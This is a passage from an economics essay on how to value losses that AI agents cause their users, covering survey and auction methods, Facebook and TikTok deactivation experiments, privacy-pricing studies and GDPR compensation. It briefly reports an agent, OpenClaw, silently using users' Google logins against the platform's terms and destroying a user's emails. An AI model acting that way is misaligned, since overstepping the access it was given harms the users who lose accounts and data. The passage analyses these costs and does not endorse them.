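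An agent has no legislature to turn to, but instead of using a number it can follow a fixed rule, such as never sending a medical document without approval. For rare and serious mistakes, such a rule may be better than a figure the principal made up when the agent asked. A rule that covers hundreds of harmless messages becomes a nuisance, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth checking.

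### Who gains from a false answer

Carson and Groves asked when a person answering a survey would do best by telling the truth. Let v be what the plan is worth to her, t the tax, and d the amount by which her yes raises the chance that the government adopts the plan. If she will have to pay the tax once it does, then

expected gain from saying yes = d × (v − t)

When d is above zero, this is positive if v is greater than t and negative if v is less. However small d is, she does best by voting yes when the plan is worth more to her than it costs and no when it is worth less, so the question is incentive-compatible. If d is zero, her answer makes no difference to her, and theory doesn't predict whether she will answer honestly. Incentive compatibility also requires the question to be a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that has no effect on later offers. The second question in the Exxon survey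 broke this condition, since respondents might take a changed price as a sign that the government was wasting money or had cut the quality of the plan.

Incentives change when payment is voluntary. Someone who wants a charity to protect a river has reason to tell a survey that she would donate, because her answer encourages the charity to start a campaign and she can still leave the donating to others. She also has reason to say she would buy a new product, so that it reaches the shops and she can decide later. If the product is already on sale, she may do better to sound reluctant, in the hope of a lower price. And if a company will pay her whatever she says a loss was worth, she gains by naming a high figure, which is what courts worry about with sentimental value.

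### When the agent does the asking

Suppose an agent is about to send a user's medical letter to her insurer and asks her, "How bad would it be if I sent this to the wrong person?" She will probably say "very bad". She loses nothing by saying so, and it may make the agent more careful. But the agent learns little from this, because it doesn't know whether she is picturing her employer or a stranger who deletes the letter unread. People in the Exxon survey likewise pictured spills of different sizes.

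The agent could do better by naming the likely mistake and offering a precaution that would take some of the user's time: "Your address book has two people called Anna Berg, and one of them is your manager. I can hold all medical letters until you approve them, which would take you about 12 minutes a week. Shall I?" At 25 an hour, those 12 minutes are worth 5. If her approval would remove a 1 in 200 weekly chance of a leak to her manager, saying yes implies that she values the loss at 1,000 or more (5 ÷ 0.005), and saying no implies a lower value. Because the agent will act on her answer and she will spend the time if she agrees, her answer is closer to a revealed preference than to a survey response.

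It still has weaknesses. People understand small probabilities poorly, as Carson acknowledges, so "about once in four years" might work better than "1 in 200". If she can switch the checks off tomorrow, saying yes commits her to very little. And if she has learned that the agent offers a quicker check whenever she refuses, she has a reason to refuse the first offer even when it is worth accepting.

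Some difficulties of valuing a coastline disappear when the loss is private. The principal knows her manager far better than most Americans knew Prince William Sound, so the agent has less to explain. She cannot leave other households to pay for protecting her letter, and she would get little moral satisfaction from protecting her own privacy. Moral satisfaction could matter again if the letter were about a friend, since she might then want to sound considerate.

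A single principal cannot supply a sample. Alaska's researchers could combine 1,043 votes at four prices, and random errors in individual answers partly cancelled out. Her one vote shows only whether her value is above or below the price she was asked about, and asking again at other prices brings back the problem with follow-up questions. An agent's provider could survey thousands of users and use the average as a starting value, but people vary too much for it to fit everyone. In the Exxon survey, Carson and colleagues predicted median WTP from people's characteristics, and the predictions ranged from less than $1 to $421.

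Testing for scope is also harder with one person. Researchers describe the small loss to one group and the large loss to another, so that nobody can adjust one answer to fit the other. A principal who has just put a value on a leak to one colleague can easily name a bigger number for a leak to the whole office, even if she hasn't thought about either.

Arrow and colleagues suggested a question that may suit her better. They noted that market researchers measure relative demand more accurately than absolute demand, and proposed carefully valuing a few standard oil spills, then asking people whether a new spill was more or less serious than those. An agent could ask whether sending the letter to her manager would be worse than losing a week of email or paying a 200 parking fine. If she says it would be worse than the fine but not as bad as losing the email, the agent has a rough range without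 asking her to invent a price.

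## A suspended account: what people would accept to lose access

In February 2026 Google blocked some paying customers from Antigravity, its platform for writing software with AI agents. They had connected Antigravity to OpenClaw, the agent that trashed Summer Yue's emails the same month. OpenClaw used their log-ins to send its own requests to Google's Gemini models. Varun Mohan, the Google engineer in charge of Antigravity, said that a surge in this "malicious usage" had made the service much worse for other customers. He accepted that some of the blocked customers hadn't known they were breaking Google's terms, as VentureBeat reported.

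Some of them may not have known what their agent was doing. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one subscriber wrote that OpenClaw had silently used the Antigravity login by default, and that this became clear only after the agent had sent its requests.

Google said it had cut access only to Antigravity, but several users disagreed. The Indian Express' *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in ‘malicious usage’* (2026) mentions forum posts about lost access to Gmail and to Workspace, Google's office software. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a screenshot of an email saying that Google had disabled a user's whole account. The email cited only a policy violation and did not mention OpenClaw. These reports don't establish that OpenClaw caused any wider closure, and other customers on the forum said they had lost only Antigravity.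 On 27 February Google announced that it was readmitting everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, though the tools were still against its terms.

People worried about this again in November, when a developer's post about losing his Google account while trying to use Antigravity spread widely. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed its defences against hijackers. Google also said that users who misuse Antigravity lose access only to that service, and only after a warning.

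The damage figure depends heavily on what Google closes. Someone on the $250-a-month plan who loses Antigravity for two weeks pays about $115 for a service she doesn't receive. Suppose she would value the loss of her whole Google account at $5,000. If the chance of a suspension is 1 in 50, the expected loss is about $2 for Antigravity and $100 for the whole account. The $115 comes from a market price, but the $5,000 is invented, because Google charges nothing for an ordinary Gmail account. Economists have valued free accounts, mostly on social media, by paying people to give them up for a while.

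### Getting people to state an honest price

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure (BDM), named after the three researchers who published it in 1964, removes the incentive to name a high figure by leaving the payment to chance:

1. The participant states the least she would accept to give up her account.
2. A computer draws a price at random, ignoring her answer.
3. If the price is at least as high as her stated minimum, she receives that price and gives up the account.
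4. If the price is lower, she keeps the account and receives nothing.

Her answer affects whether the deal goes ahead but not how much she gets. Suppose her true minimum is 60, and every price from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If she says 90 and the computer draws 75, she misses a deal that would have left her 15 better off. If she says 40 and the computer draws 50, she has to give up the account for 10 less than it is worth to her. Let V be her true minimum and s the minimum she states. Averaged over all the possible prices,

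expected gain = ((100 − V)² − (s − V)²) ÷ 200

The first square doesn't depend on what she says. The second reduces the gain unless s equals V, so she does best by telling the truth.

| Stated minimum | Expected gain if the true minimum is 60 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 40 | 6 |
| 60 | 8 |
| 90 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 |

The procedure is therefore incentive-compatible if the participant understands it and knows her own minimum, but she may not do either. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used BDM with young TikTok users in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, and excluded the 15 per cent who failed a question checking that they understood it.

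BDM also requires someone who will really pay and participants who will really give up the account. An agent's provider could arrange this with volunteers for a four-week suspension, but it would struggle to do so for permanent closure, since few people would let a random draw decide whether they lose a lifetime's correspondence.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off the site for about a month. The median was $100. Among the 61 per cent who wanted less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The rest of the 61 per cent carried on as usual.

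Those who left spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. They also reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports that the improvement was 25 to 40 per cent of what people usually gain from therapy. Yet when the researchers asked how much they would want to be paid to stay away for another month, the median answer was still about $86.

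It seems odd to demand $86 for a second month off Facebook when that month will probably be slightly better than one spent on it. Sunstein suggests people may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it too little. They may also care about following the news and keeping up with relatives even if doing so makes them a bit more anxious. If so, WTA includes value that a mood questionnaire leaves out, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a suspension did any harm.

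A far larger experiment produced lower prices. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, analysed answers from 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries. They mainly tested whether people value Facebook more without advertisements, and found no significant difference. They made each person one take-it-or-leave-it offer of a random amount between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, rather than using BDM. A few of those who accepted, and none of those who refused, would later receive the offer for real. The median WTA was about $31, or $49 in the United States.

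Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their figure is lower than Allcott's largely because they sampled a broader range of users than Allcott's team, which recruited people through advertisements on Facebook. But $31 may be too low. Participants could open a second account or come back early, so accepting the offer did not mean losing access completely. And when the researchers emailed real offers to 381 people who had said yes, only 170 accepted and 113 stayed away for the month. Some probably never saw the email, and others may have found they wanted more money than they had thought.

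### A dollar to keep it, fifty-nine to give it up

These experiments measured WTA, not what people would pay to keep their accounts. In April 2018 Sunstein randomly split 439 Facebook users into two groups. One group said how much they would pay each month to use Facebook. The median was $1, and nearly half would pay nothing. The other group said how much someone would have to pay them each month to stop using it, and the median was $59. A larger national survey found the same pattern among Facebook users, with medians of $5 to use it and $99 to stop.

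Both surveys were hypothetical, so people might behave differently with real money. But $59 is close to what people demanded in the experiments with real payments, so the $1 figure looks like the strange one.

Income explains almost none of the gap. With y as monthly income and the same utility function as in the earlier photograph example,

WTP = y × WTA ÷ (y + WTA)

For someone with an income of $3,000 a month who would accept $59, this gives a willingness to pay of $57.86. She would be willing to pay only $1 only if her income were $1.02 a month.

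A lack of substitutes doesn't explain the gap either, since the formula already assumes that nothing she can buy would replace the account. It does help explain why people want as much as $59, because a rival network is a poor replacement for someone whose friends aren't on it. Income and substitutes would matter much more for a mailbox holding twenty years of letters.

Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, explains more of the gap. In experiments with coffee mugs and lottery tickets, people typically want about twice as much to give something up as others would pay to get it. Halving $59 gives about $30, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

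Sunstein's preferred explanation for much of the rest is protest. Facebook had always been free, and people who resented a monthly fee may have answered $0 to object, much as some people in the Exxon survey objected that oil companies should pay for the escort ships. He also suspects that some users think their time on Facebook is wasted and see no reason to pay for it. Finally, he suggests that the higher figure may be more than people would ask for on reflection, because a question about being paid may not make them think of what else they could buy, as a question about paying does.

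### Which explanation supports using WTA

When an agent gets a user's account closed, willingness to accept (WTA) fits her loss because it takes having the account as the starting point, and she never agreed to give it up. But whether she should receive the full measured WTA depends on why it is so high.

The case for using WTA is clearest when nothing can replace the account, because a payment based on WTP would then undercompensate her. With loss aversion, it matters whether the distress is real and lasts. If she misses her old account for months, WTA ought to include that distress. But if she expected to miss it terribly and stopped thinking about it after ten days, her WTA overstated the loss. The fall in WTA from $100 to $86 after a month away from Facebook suggests a small error of this kind.

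Protest answers are a good reason to ignore the $1, but they don't show that $59 is right. If people ask for too much because they forget what else money can buy, WTA needs a discount, and these studies didn't measure how large it should be. Prices from real offers are still a better starting point than survey answers, because a person who asks for too much risks missing a payment she would have accepted.

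Even a perfectly measured median is too low for half of the users in an experiment. They can refuse the offer, but users whose accounts are suspended have no such choice. If a provider pays everyone $49 for a lost month of Facebook, a user who would have held out for $200 is still $151 worse off by her own reckoning.

The reason people's willingness to pay differs from their willingness to accept also matters for steering. Cook and Graham's finding that the two almost meet for small risks assumes that income causes the gap. Loss aversion could keep them apart even when the risk is tiny. An agent that picks a figure between the two is then judging how much weight its principal's dislike of losses deserves.

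### When other people leave too

All the prices so far assume that one person leaves and everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, varied that assumption in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Using a version of BDM, they first asked how much a student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Then they asked how much she would need if they were also paying the other participating students at her university to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or would need to be paid, for all of them to leave together, herself included.

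| What happens | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | She wants $55 | She wants $47 |
| She leaves when the others are also leaving | She wants $39 | She wants $37 |
| They choose for everyone, including her, to leave | She would pay $24 | She would pay $6 |

The figures are averages. In the last case, 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave.

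The first and last rows are consistent. Compared with being at a university where nobody uses TikTok, the average student is $24 worse off when she and everyone else use it, and $79 worse off when she alone leaves, because she still lives among people who use TikTok and now misses what they share. Leaving alone would therefore make her $55 worse off than staying, so she stays even though she would prefer that nobody used it.

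When asked similar questions about map apps, students on average wanted payment in return for everyone losing access. The TikTok result is therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of phones or technology companies, but it may not apply to all users. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app may like it less than those who declined.

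A TikTok account has no single true value, even for one student over one month. If an agent gets her account suspended, the $55 is the relevant figure, because her friends stay on the platform without her. The agent's provider could not fairly tell her that she has lost nothing because most users would be happier if TikTok closed. But if a popular agent got a whole university suspended at once, multiplying $55 by the number of students would overstate the loss, because the figure includes a fear of missing out that would largely disappear when their friends lost access too.

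Her price also depends on which other accounts she still has. In early January 2025, a law was about to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Bursztyn and colleagues used this uncertainty in an experiment with 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27, who on average put the chance of a ban at 46 per cent. Each person stated a price for giving up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks in three situations: TikTok stayed available, they alone had given it up for money, or the government had banned it for everyone. The table shows how much higher the average price was in the last two situations than when TikTok stayed available.

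| App | Only this user has left TikTok | Everyone has lost TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | +$7.48 | +$21.13 |
| YouTube | +$10.59 | +$22.69 |
| Snapchat | −$0.12 | +$7.72 |

Someone without TikTok has more use for YouTube, so she wants more money to give up YouTube as well. If everyone loses TikTok, her friends are likely to move to other apps, making those apps more valuable to her. Snapchat, which people use mainly for messages, gained value only when friends moved too.

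Adding up the prices of its separate services can therefore misstate the value of a Google account. If two services can stand in for each other, the sum is too low, because each price is measured while the user still has the other service. In the experiment, adding the separate prices of TikTok and YouTube would miss the extra $10.59. But if one service depends on another, the sum may be too high. If a user needs Gmail to reset the password of her online calendar, the price of losing Gmail may already include the calendar, and adding the two prices would count the calendar twice.

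### What a permanent closure adds

People in the deactivation experiments got their accounts back as they had left them. They also knew in advance when they would leave, so they could warn friends or save a photograph they expected to need. If an agent breaks a platform's rules, its user may lose the account permanently and without notice.

One customer in the forum thread *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026) had held a Google account for half a lifetime. It contained backups and every photograph since the customer's first smartphone, and the customer used it to log in to many other websites. The customer had lost access only to Antigravity, but the description shows that the price people would accept to lose access for four weeks covers little of what such an account is worth to its owner.

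Suppose Google permanently closes a user's account after her agent breaks a rule. She used it to sign in to 40 other services, and setting up a new log-in for each takes 15 minutes. That is ten hours, or 250 at 25 an hour. Telling 60 people her new address takes another two hours, or 50. These replacement costs are a fair measure only if she would actually do the work. They also leave out some of her losses. For example, if a former colleague writes to the old address in three years, he will get no answer and she will never know he wrote.

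She might also value the loss of her photographs and letters at 5,000 if the account held the only copies, as in the earlier example of the Davidovs, or at almost nothing if she had recently downloaded everything. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* points worried users to Google Takeout, a free tool for downloading a copy. An agent could suggest doing this before it connects to the account. The backup would greatly reduce L, though it wouldn't make a suspension less likely.

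### From four weeks to for ever

It is tempting to take a monthly price and multiply. At $31 a month, losing Facebook for ten years would come to $3,720.

That may be far too much, because people adapt. Many would find another way to reach their friends long before ten years had passed. Allcott's participants wanted 14 per cent less for a second month than for the first. If their price kept falling at that rate each month, which nobody has tested, a year's absence would be worth about $600 instead of $1,200, and a permanent one about $714.

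It may also be far too little. Friends will put up with four weeks of silence, but after a year they may have stopped sending invitations. The monthly price of access also leaves out the value of the stored photographs. In the example of the closed Google account, the history alone was worth 5,000, more than ten years of Facebook at the median price.

It is safer to multiply only the part of the loss that grows with time. If the principal needs three months to get used to a new mailbox, and she values the loss from disruption at 31 a month, lost access accounts for 93. The new log-ins, the messages to her contacts and the lost history are one-time losses that add 5,300. A provider that counted only the 93 would value less than 2 per cent of the damage.

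Dividing a monthly price by the number of days is no better for short suspensions. At $31 a month, losing an account for a day is valued at about $1. That might be right for a quiet Sunday, but it is too low for a day when a visa office emails the principal a code that she must enter by midnight.

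## Leaked personal data in experiments: why valuations disagree

When an agent attaches its user's medical letter to the wrong email, she loses control over who knows what it says, though she still has the letter and her account. Economists usually value this kind of loss by offering people money for their personal information. The results range from people accepting a few cents to people refusing to sell at all.

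### Ten dollars in private or twelve on record

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Assistants outside two women's clothing shops offered shoppers a gift card for filling in a short survey. The survey was only a pretext for handing out the cards. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to what she bought with it.

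Some women received one of the cards and could then swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two, and the researchers varied which card the information sheet described first.

| Starting point | Shoppers | Share who took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Already held the $10 card | 71 | 52.1% |
| Free choice, $10 card listed first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card listed first | 60 | 26.7% |
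| Already held the $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

All these women chose between the same two outcomes, $10 with anonymity or $12 with a record of their shopping. Those holding the $10 card were deciding whether to sell their privacy for $2, while those holding the $12 card were deciding whether to buy it for the same amount. Since the outcomes were identical, income can't explain the difference here, although it could with the family photographs. A shopper with settled preferences would pick the same card from any starting point, so the four shares should have been roughly equal, but the first was more than five times the last.

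The order of the descriptions seemed to matter less, and the difference between the two middle groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Confusion probably doesn't explain these results, because in a fifth group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 96 per cent of the women took it.

To turn these shares into dollar values, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. The average value is then $1.04 for women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 for those who started with the tracked one. Willingness to accept is therefore about 5.5 times willingness to pay, while an earlier review of ordinary goods found an average ratio of 2.9.

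Acquisti and colleagues concluded that the value people put on privacy depends on how they are asked. They objected to the common argument that people who give up their data for small rewards must not care about it. Nine in ten women with the tracked card declined to pay $2 for privacy, but about half of a similar group refused to sell it for the same amount. The experiment used small sums and only one kind of information, and women with the tracked card could use it for groceries and pay cash for anything embarrassing. People might value their medical records more consistently.

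A leak, like a suspended account, takes away something the principal already had, so she is closer to the women who started with the anonymous card.

### Disliking exposure and fearing its consequences

People have two kinds of reason to keep information private, and Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, measured them separately. An intrinsic preference is a taste for privacy itself. Someone may hate the thought of a stranger reading her diary even if nothing in it could hurt her. An instrumental preference comes from the economic loss she expects if a particular person or company learns something, as when a reckless driver hides his habits from an insurer. If c is the value of the first and D is the expected loss, then the least she would accept to disclose the information is

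WTA = c + D

D can be negative, since a careful driver may get a cheaper policy by showing how he drives.

Lin first gave people a market research survey that included questions about their income, age, children and shopping plans. She then asked which answers they would share with a fictitious smartwatch company. Each answer they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. In one group, the payment didn't depend on what the answers revealed, so D was about zero and their choices showed c alone. In the other group, people received more if they looked like good customers and less if they didn't, so people who looked like poor customers had a reason to hide their answers. Because Lin already had everyone's answers, she could see the ones people refused to share.

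Her final sample had 2,583 people. These are some of her estimates of c:

| Information | Mean | Median | Amount that 97.5% of people would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | $2.37 | $2.07 | $4.31 |
| Household income | $1.87 | $1.55 | $3.82 |
| Plans to buy a device | $1.83 | $1.35 | $5.08 |
| Postcode | $0.99 | $0.80 | $2.92 |
| Gender | $0.14 | $0.01 | $2.19 |

Most people would reveal their gender for almost nothing, but a few wanted 15 times the mean. Across the nine items Lin asked about, the mean valuations add up to $10.34 for the whole profile, and the upper-end valuations add up to $29.72. The higher total applies only to someone who guards all nine items unusually closely.

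These prices leave out D by design, and after a leak D may be by far the larger part. D depends on who reads the leaked data. If a leaked letter reveals a diagnosis that could keep a woman from being promoted, D is high when her manager reads it and close to zero when a stranger in another country does. D is also close to zero if she had already told her manager about the illness.

Richer people in Lin's second group stood to gain by revealing their income, but they also tended to have a stronger preference for keeping it private, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This counts against the idea that people who want privacy must have something to hide. So if a principal objects to sharing a harmless document, her agent shouldn't assume she is exaggerating.

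### What an average does to the people far from it

Suppose an agent has 1,000 users. For 950 of them, a leaked medical letter would be a loss of 20, because the letter is about something like a sprained ankle. The other 50 have letters about a psychiatric admission or an HIV test, and value a leak at 5,000. The mean is 269, far too high for the first group and far too low for the second. As with suspended accounts, paying everyone the same amount would greatly undercompensate the people with the most serious losses.

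Using the average also leads to poor decisions before a leak. Suppose a check takes time the user values at 1 and removes a 1 per cent risk of a leak.

| How the agent decides | Letters it checks | Losses avoided | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the mean, 269 | 1,000 | 2,690 | 1,000 | 1,690 |
| Uses the median, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows which letters are sensitive | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 |

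Using the mean works better than using the median, but 950 people then pay 1 each for a check worth 0.20 to them. The agent could often avoid this without asking anyone for a price, because it can read whether the letter is about a sprained ankle or an HIV test.

### How a form changes the answer

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2024), Lin and Strulov-Shlain asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would accept to share data with researchers and advertisers. Participants separately valued their profile page, their posts, their likes, their list of friends and followers, and their answers to the survey. For each, they said yes or no to a list of prices and then typed an exact figure. A computer drew the price at random, as in BDM, the procedure used to value TikTok accounts, and each participant had a 2 per cent chance that the sale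 would be real.

The researchers varied the range of prices listed on the form and its default answers. Some people saw prices from $0 to $50 and others saw prices from $50 to $100. Everyone could still type any figure, and the researchers told them that the list didn't affect the price the computer would draw. Some forms came with every "yes" already ticked (opt-out), some with every "no" ticked (opt-in), and the rest with no ticks.

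The low price list reduced valuations by 37 per cent compared with the high one, and the opt-out default reduced them by 22 per cent compared with opt-in. In a 2023 draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain gave ranges of 37 to 53 per cent for the list and 14 to 22 per cent for the default, because both effects depended on how they treated very high answers. They regard the experiment as a proof of concept and don't expect the same percentages elsewhere.

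People refused to sell at any price more often after seeing the low list (21.2 per cent of the time) than after seeing the high list (15.5 per cent), so the low list didn't lower everyone's valuation. Some may have found the low prices insulting. Others may have wanted so much more than the listed prices that they didn't bother to work out a figure.

The answers still made some sense. People wanted more money for a longer history of posts and likes, and on average about $29 more for their list of friends than for their survey answers. The differences between kinds of data persisted when the researchers looked only at each person's first valuation. People may therefore be better at ranking their data than at pricing it. This is a reason for an agent to ask whether one leak would be worse than another, as Arrow and colleagues suggested for oil spills.

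An agent's provider could easily use these effects. To pay little for leaks, it could ask, "Would 5, 10 or 20 make up for this?" with 10 already selected. To sell an expensive privacy add-on, it could start the list at 50. In the Facebook experiment, people who were younger, poorer or less educated tended both to ask for less and to respond more to the form, so a provider that paid whatever users asked for would probably pay these people least.

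An agent could also unintentionally change a user's answer by mentioning a price it had found online. Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022), in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, measured what people would accept for their social media data before and after telling them its market value, and people revised their valuations. Market prices are useful to someone who wants to sell their data, but someone whose medical letter has leaked may also shift their answer towards the market price.

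Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners people saw while browsing the web. Hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly affected what they chose, but changing the order or colour of the buttons made little difference. Many people closed the banner without choosing, and many wrongly believed that closing it meant refusing cookies, though most American websites treat it as acceptance. Similarly, an agent that takes silence as permission to share a file may be doing something its principal meant to refuse.

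People may also prefer not to know what they are agreeing to. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* reports an experiment in which people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy gave up their data for a small bonus if they could avoid seeing the consequences. If an agent puts "this folder includes your therapist's invoices" behind a link marked "details", the user's quick approval is weak evidence of how much she values keeping the invoices private.

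### One buyer, thirty readers or a resale

In most of these experiments, the data goes to one organisation and no further. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* (Wu, 2025) examines what happens when the buyer can pass the data on. The 1,188 participants took a personality test and could then sell their scores, with their names attached, to anonymous people in the same study. The highest price on offer was $2.99.

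When there was one recipient and the instructions didn't mention resale, 21 per cent of participants refused every price. With 30 recipients, 29 per cent refused. When there was one recipient who could sell the scores to someone else for money, about 40 per cent refused. That share stayed about the same even when the second buyer came from the same pool of participants as the first, so fear of an unknown company cannot fully explain the refusals. Many people evidently objected more to someone else profiting from their data than to 29 more people seeing it.

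Each participant made this choice under several conditions, which may have drawn attention to the differences between them. When Wu looked only at people's first choices, resale still deterred them more than a single recipient did, but she could no longer detect a difference between resale and 30 readers.

Counting recipients is therefore a poor way to scale up a damage figure. Going from one reader to 30 raised the price among people willing to sell by only about 10 cents. If an agent copies a salary slip to a mailing list of 30 colleagues, the loss is unlikely to be 30 times the loss from sending it to one. It may depend mostly on whether two or three particular people are on the list and whether any of them has a use for the information.

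### Why a sale price is a poor guide to a leak

The buyers in all of these sales were researchers, advertisers, an invented company or anonymous participants, and none of them knew the seller. But when an agent sends data to the wrong person, it has usually picked that person from the user's own address book, so the recipient is likely to be someone whose opinion matters to the user.

The principal also never agreed to a leak. Like a suspension, it can happen to people who would have refused any offer. In the Facebook study, 20 per cent of valuations were above $100, and Lin and Strulov-Shlain report that 18 per cent of all answers were "not at any price". Their mean of $54.20 counts every valuation above $100 as $100. If the true value of each were $1,000, the mean would be about $234. Sellers can also hold back the embarrassing parts, as Lin's participants did when they chose which answers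 to share, whereas a leak includes everything in the attachment.

But someone who refuses to sell at any price may be objecting to the idea of selling, as some Facebook users objected to paying a fee, rather than reporting an infinite loss. Most participants refused for only some kinds of data, and fewer than 4 per cent refused for all five. A provider still has to use a finite figure for that person's loss, and these experiments don't supply one.

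Sales and leaks are both hard to reverse. As Wu points out, using data doesn't use it up, so one person can sell the same file any number of times, and the person it describes usually controls only the first release. A suspended account can be restored exactly as it was, but a manager who has read about an employee's illness will still know about it after deleting the letter. A leak sometimes does little harm because the recipient notices the mistake and deletes the message unread. The agent can make this more likely by telling the principal at once.

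Finally, an inbox also contains other people's private information. When someone sells her survey answers, the information is mostly about her, but a leaked email thread may include a friend's divorce or a colleague's salary. Even a letter about her own inherited heart condition reveals something about her brother. Her WTA includes his loss only as far as she cares about it, so a full damage figure has to add the compensation he would want for himself. Concern for their friends may explain why the Facebook users refused to sell their list of friends at any price 32 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for their survey answers. They may equally have feared that their friends would find out.

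### A medical letter sent to the wrong Anna Berg

The principal in an earlier example had two contacts called Anna Berg, one her manager and the other an employee of her insurer. She had agreed to spend 12 minutes a week approving medical letters before the agent sent them. Suppose the agent doesn't recognise one of these letters as medical, because the file is called "scan0047", and sends it to her manager instead of the insurer. The letter describes an illness she has never mentioned at work.

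Suppose also that the news has a 5 per cent chance of losing her a promotion worth $8,000, and that she spends three hours, valued at $25 an hour, dealing with the mistake. The expected cost of these consequences is 0.05 × $8,000 + 3 × $25, or $475. The table shows this figure alongside those from other methods.

| Method | Figure | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $0 | A new copy of a letter she still has |
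| Gift cards, WTP | $0.19 | Hiding a few purchases from researchers |
| Gift cards, WTA | $1.04 | The same |
| Lin's nine items, mean | $10.34 | A taste for keeping personal details from an unfamiliar company |
| Facebook data, mean | $54.20 | One kind of Facebook data, with answers capped at $100 |
| Expected consequences | $475 | The risk to her promotion and her time |
| The weekly checks she agreed to | at least $1,000 | Avoiding a leak to her manager |

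Even without the zero, the highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest, mostly because the figures measure different things. None of the experiments offered people money for a medical letter or had their manager as the buyer. If the letter had gone to a former neighbour who deleted it unread, the expected consequences would fall to a few minutes of her time, but the figures from the experiments would not change.

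The last two rows both concern this letter and this reader, yet they differ by at least $525. The $475 includes only D, so part of the difference may be c, her dislike of her manager knowing at all. She may also have been thinking of her brother. Or she may have misjudged a risk of 1 in 200 a week and agreed to checks that weren't worth 12 minutes of her time. We can't tell which of these explains the difference just from the fact that she agreed.

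If the estimates behind it are sound, $475 is a reasonable minimum for compensation, because it counts only money and time. The average prices from the data sales aren't a reason to lower it, since they mostly leave out the consequences it counts.

When these figures are used to steer an agent, the choice between them matters mainly for expensive precautions. The weekly checks are worthwhile only if the loss is above $1,000, so the $475 figure would rule them out. Asking "Which Anna Berg?" whenever a name matches two contacts costs about 7 cents if it takes the principal ten seconds. If the agent would otherwise pick the wrong person one time in ten, the question is worth asking for any loss above 70 cents, including the $1.04 from the gift cards.

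## Leaked data in court: how judges set an amount

Judges in the European Union sometimes have to put a price on a medical letter, which none of those experiments did. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because an organisation broke the regulation. They can claim from the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or from the processor, which handles it for the controller. Material damage is financial loss, such as the salary from a missed promotion. The regulation's preamble also lists loss of control over data, discrimination and harm to reputation as examples of damage.

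In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, restated that a claimant must prove an infringement of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between the two. She doesn't have to prove fault, because the law presumes it unless the organisation shows otherwise, according to *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. Proving that an agent leaked a letter is therefore not enough. The user must also show that the provider was a controller or processor and broke one of the regulation's rules, for instance by failing to secure her data.

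### How little counts as damage

Article 82 doesn't define non-material damage, so the Court of Justice has worked out a definition case by case, starting in 2023 with *Österreichische Post*, a claim against the Austrian postal service. According to JD Supra's *CJEU rejects minimum threshold for GDPR*, the judges held that an infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to money, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year they added that a claimant must show she suffered some damage beyond the infringement, however slight.

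Many leaks lead to no visible misuse, but in 2024 the Court held that losing control of one's data can be damage even if nobody misuses it. Fear of later misuse can count too, but only if it is well founded. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop had handed one customer's paperwork to another and got it back within half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse did not count as damage if the other customer hadn't read the papers. A claim over a medical letter that the wrong recipient deleted unread would probably fail for the same reason.

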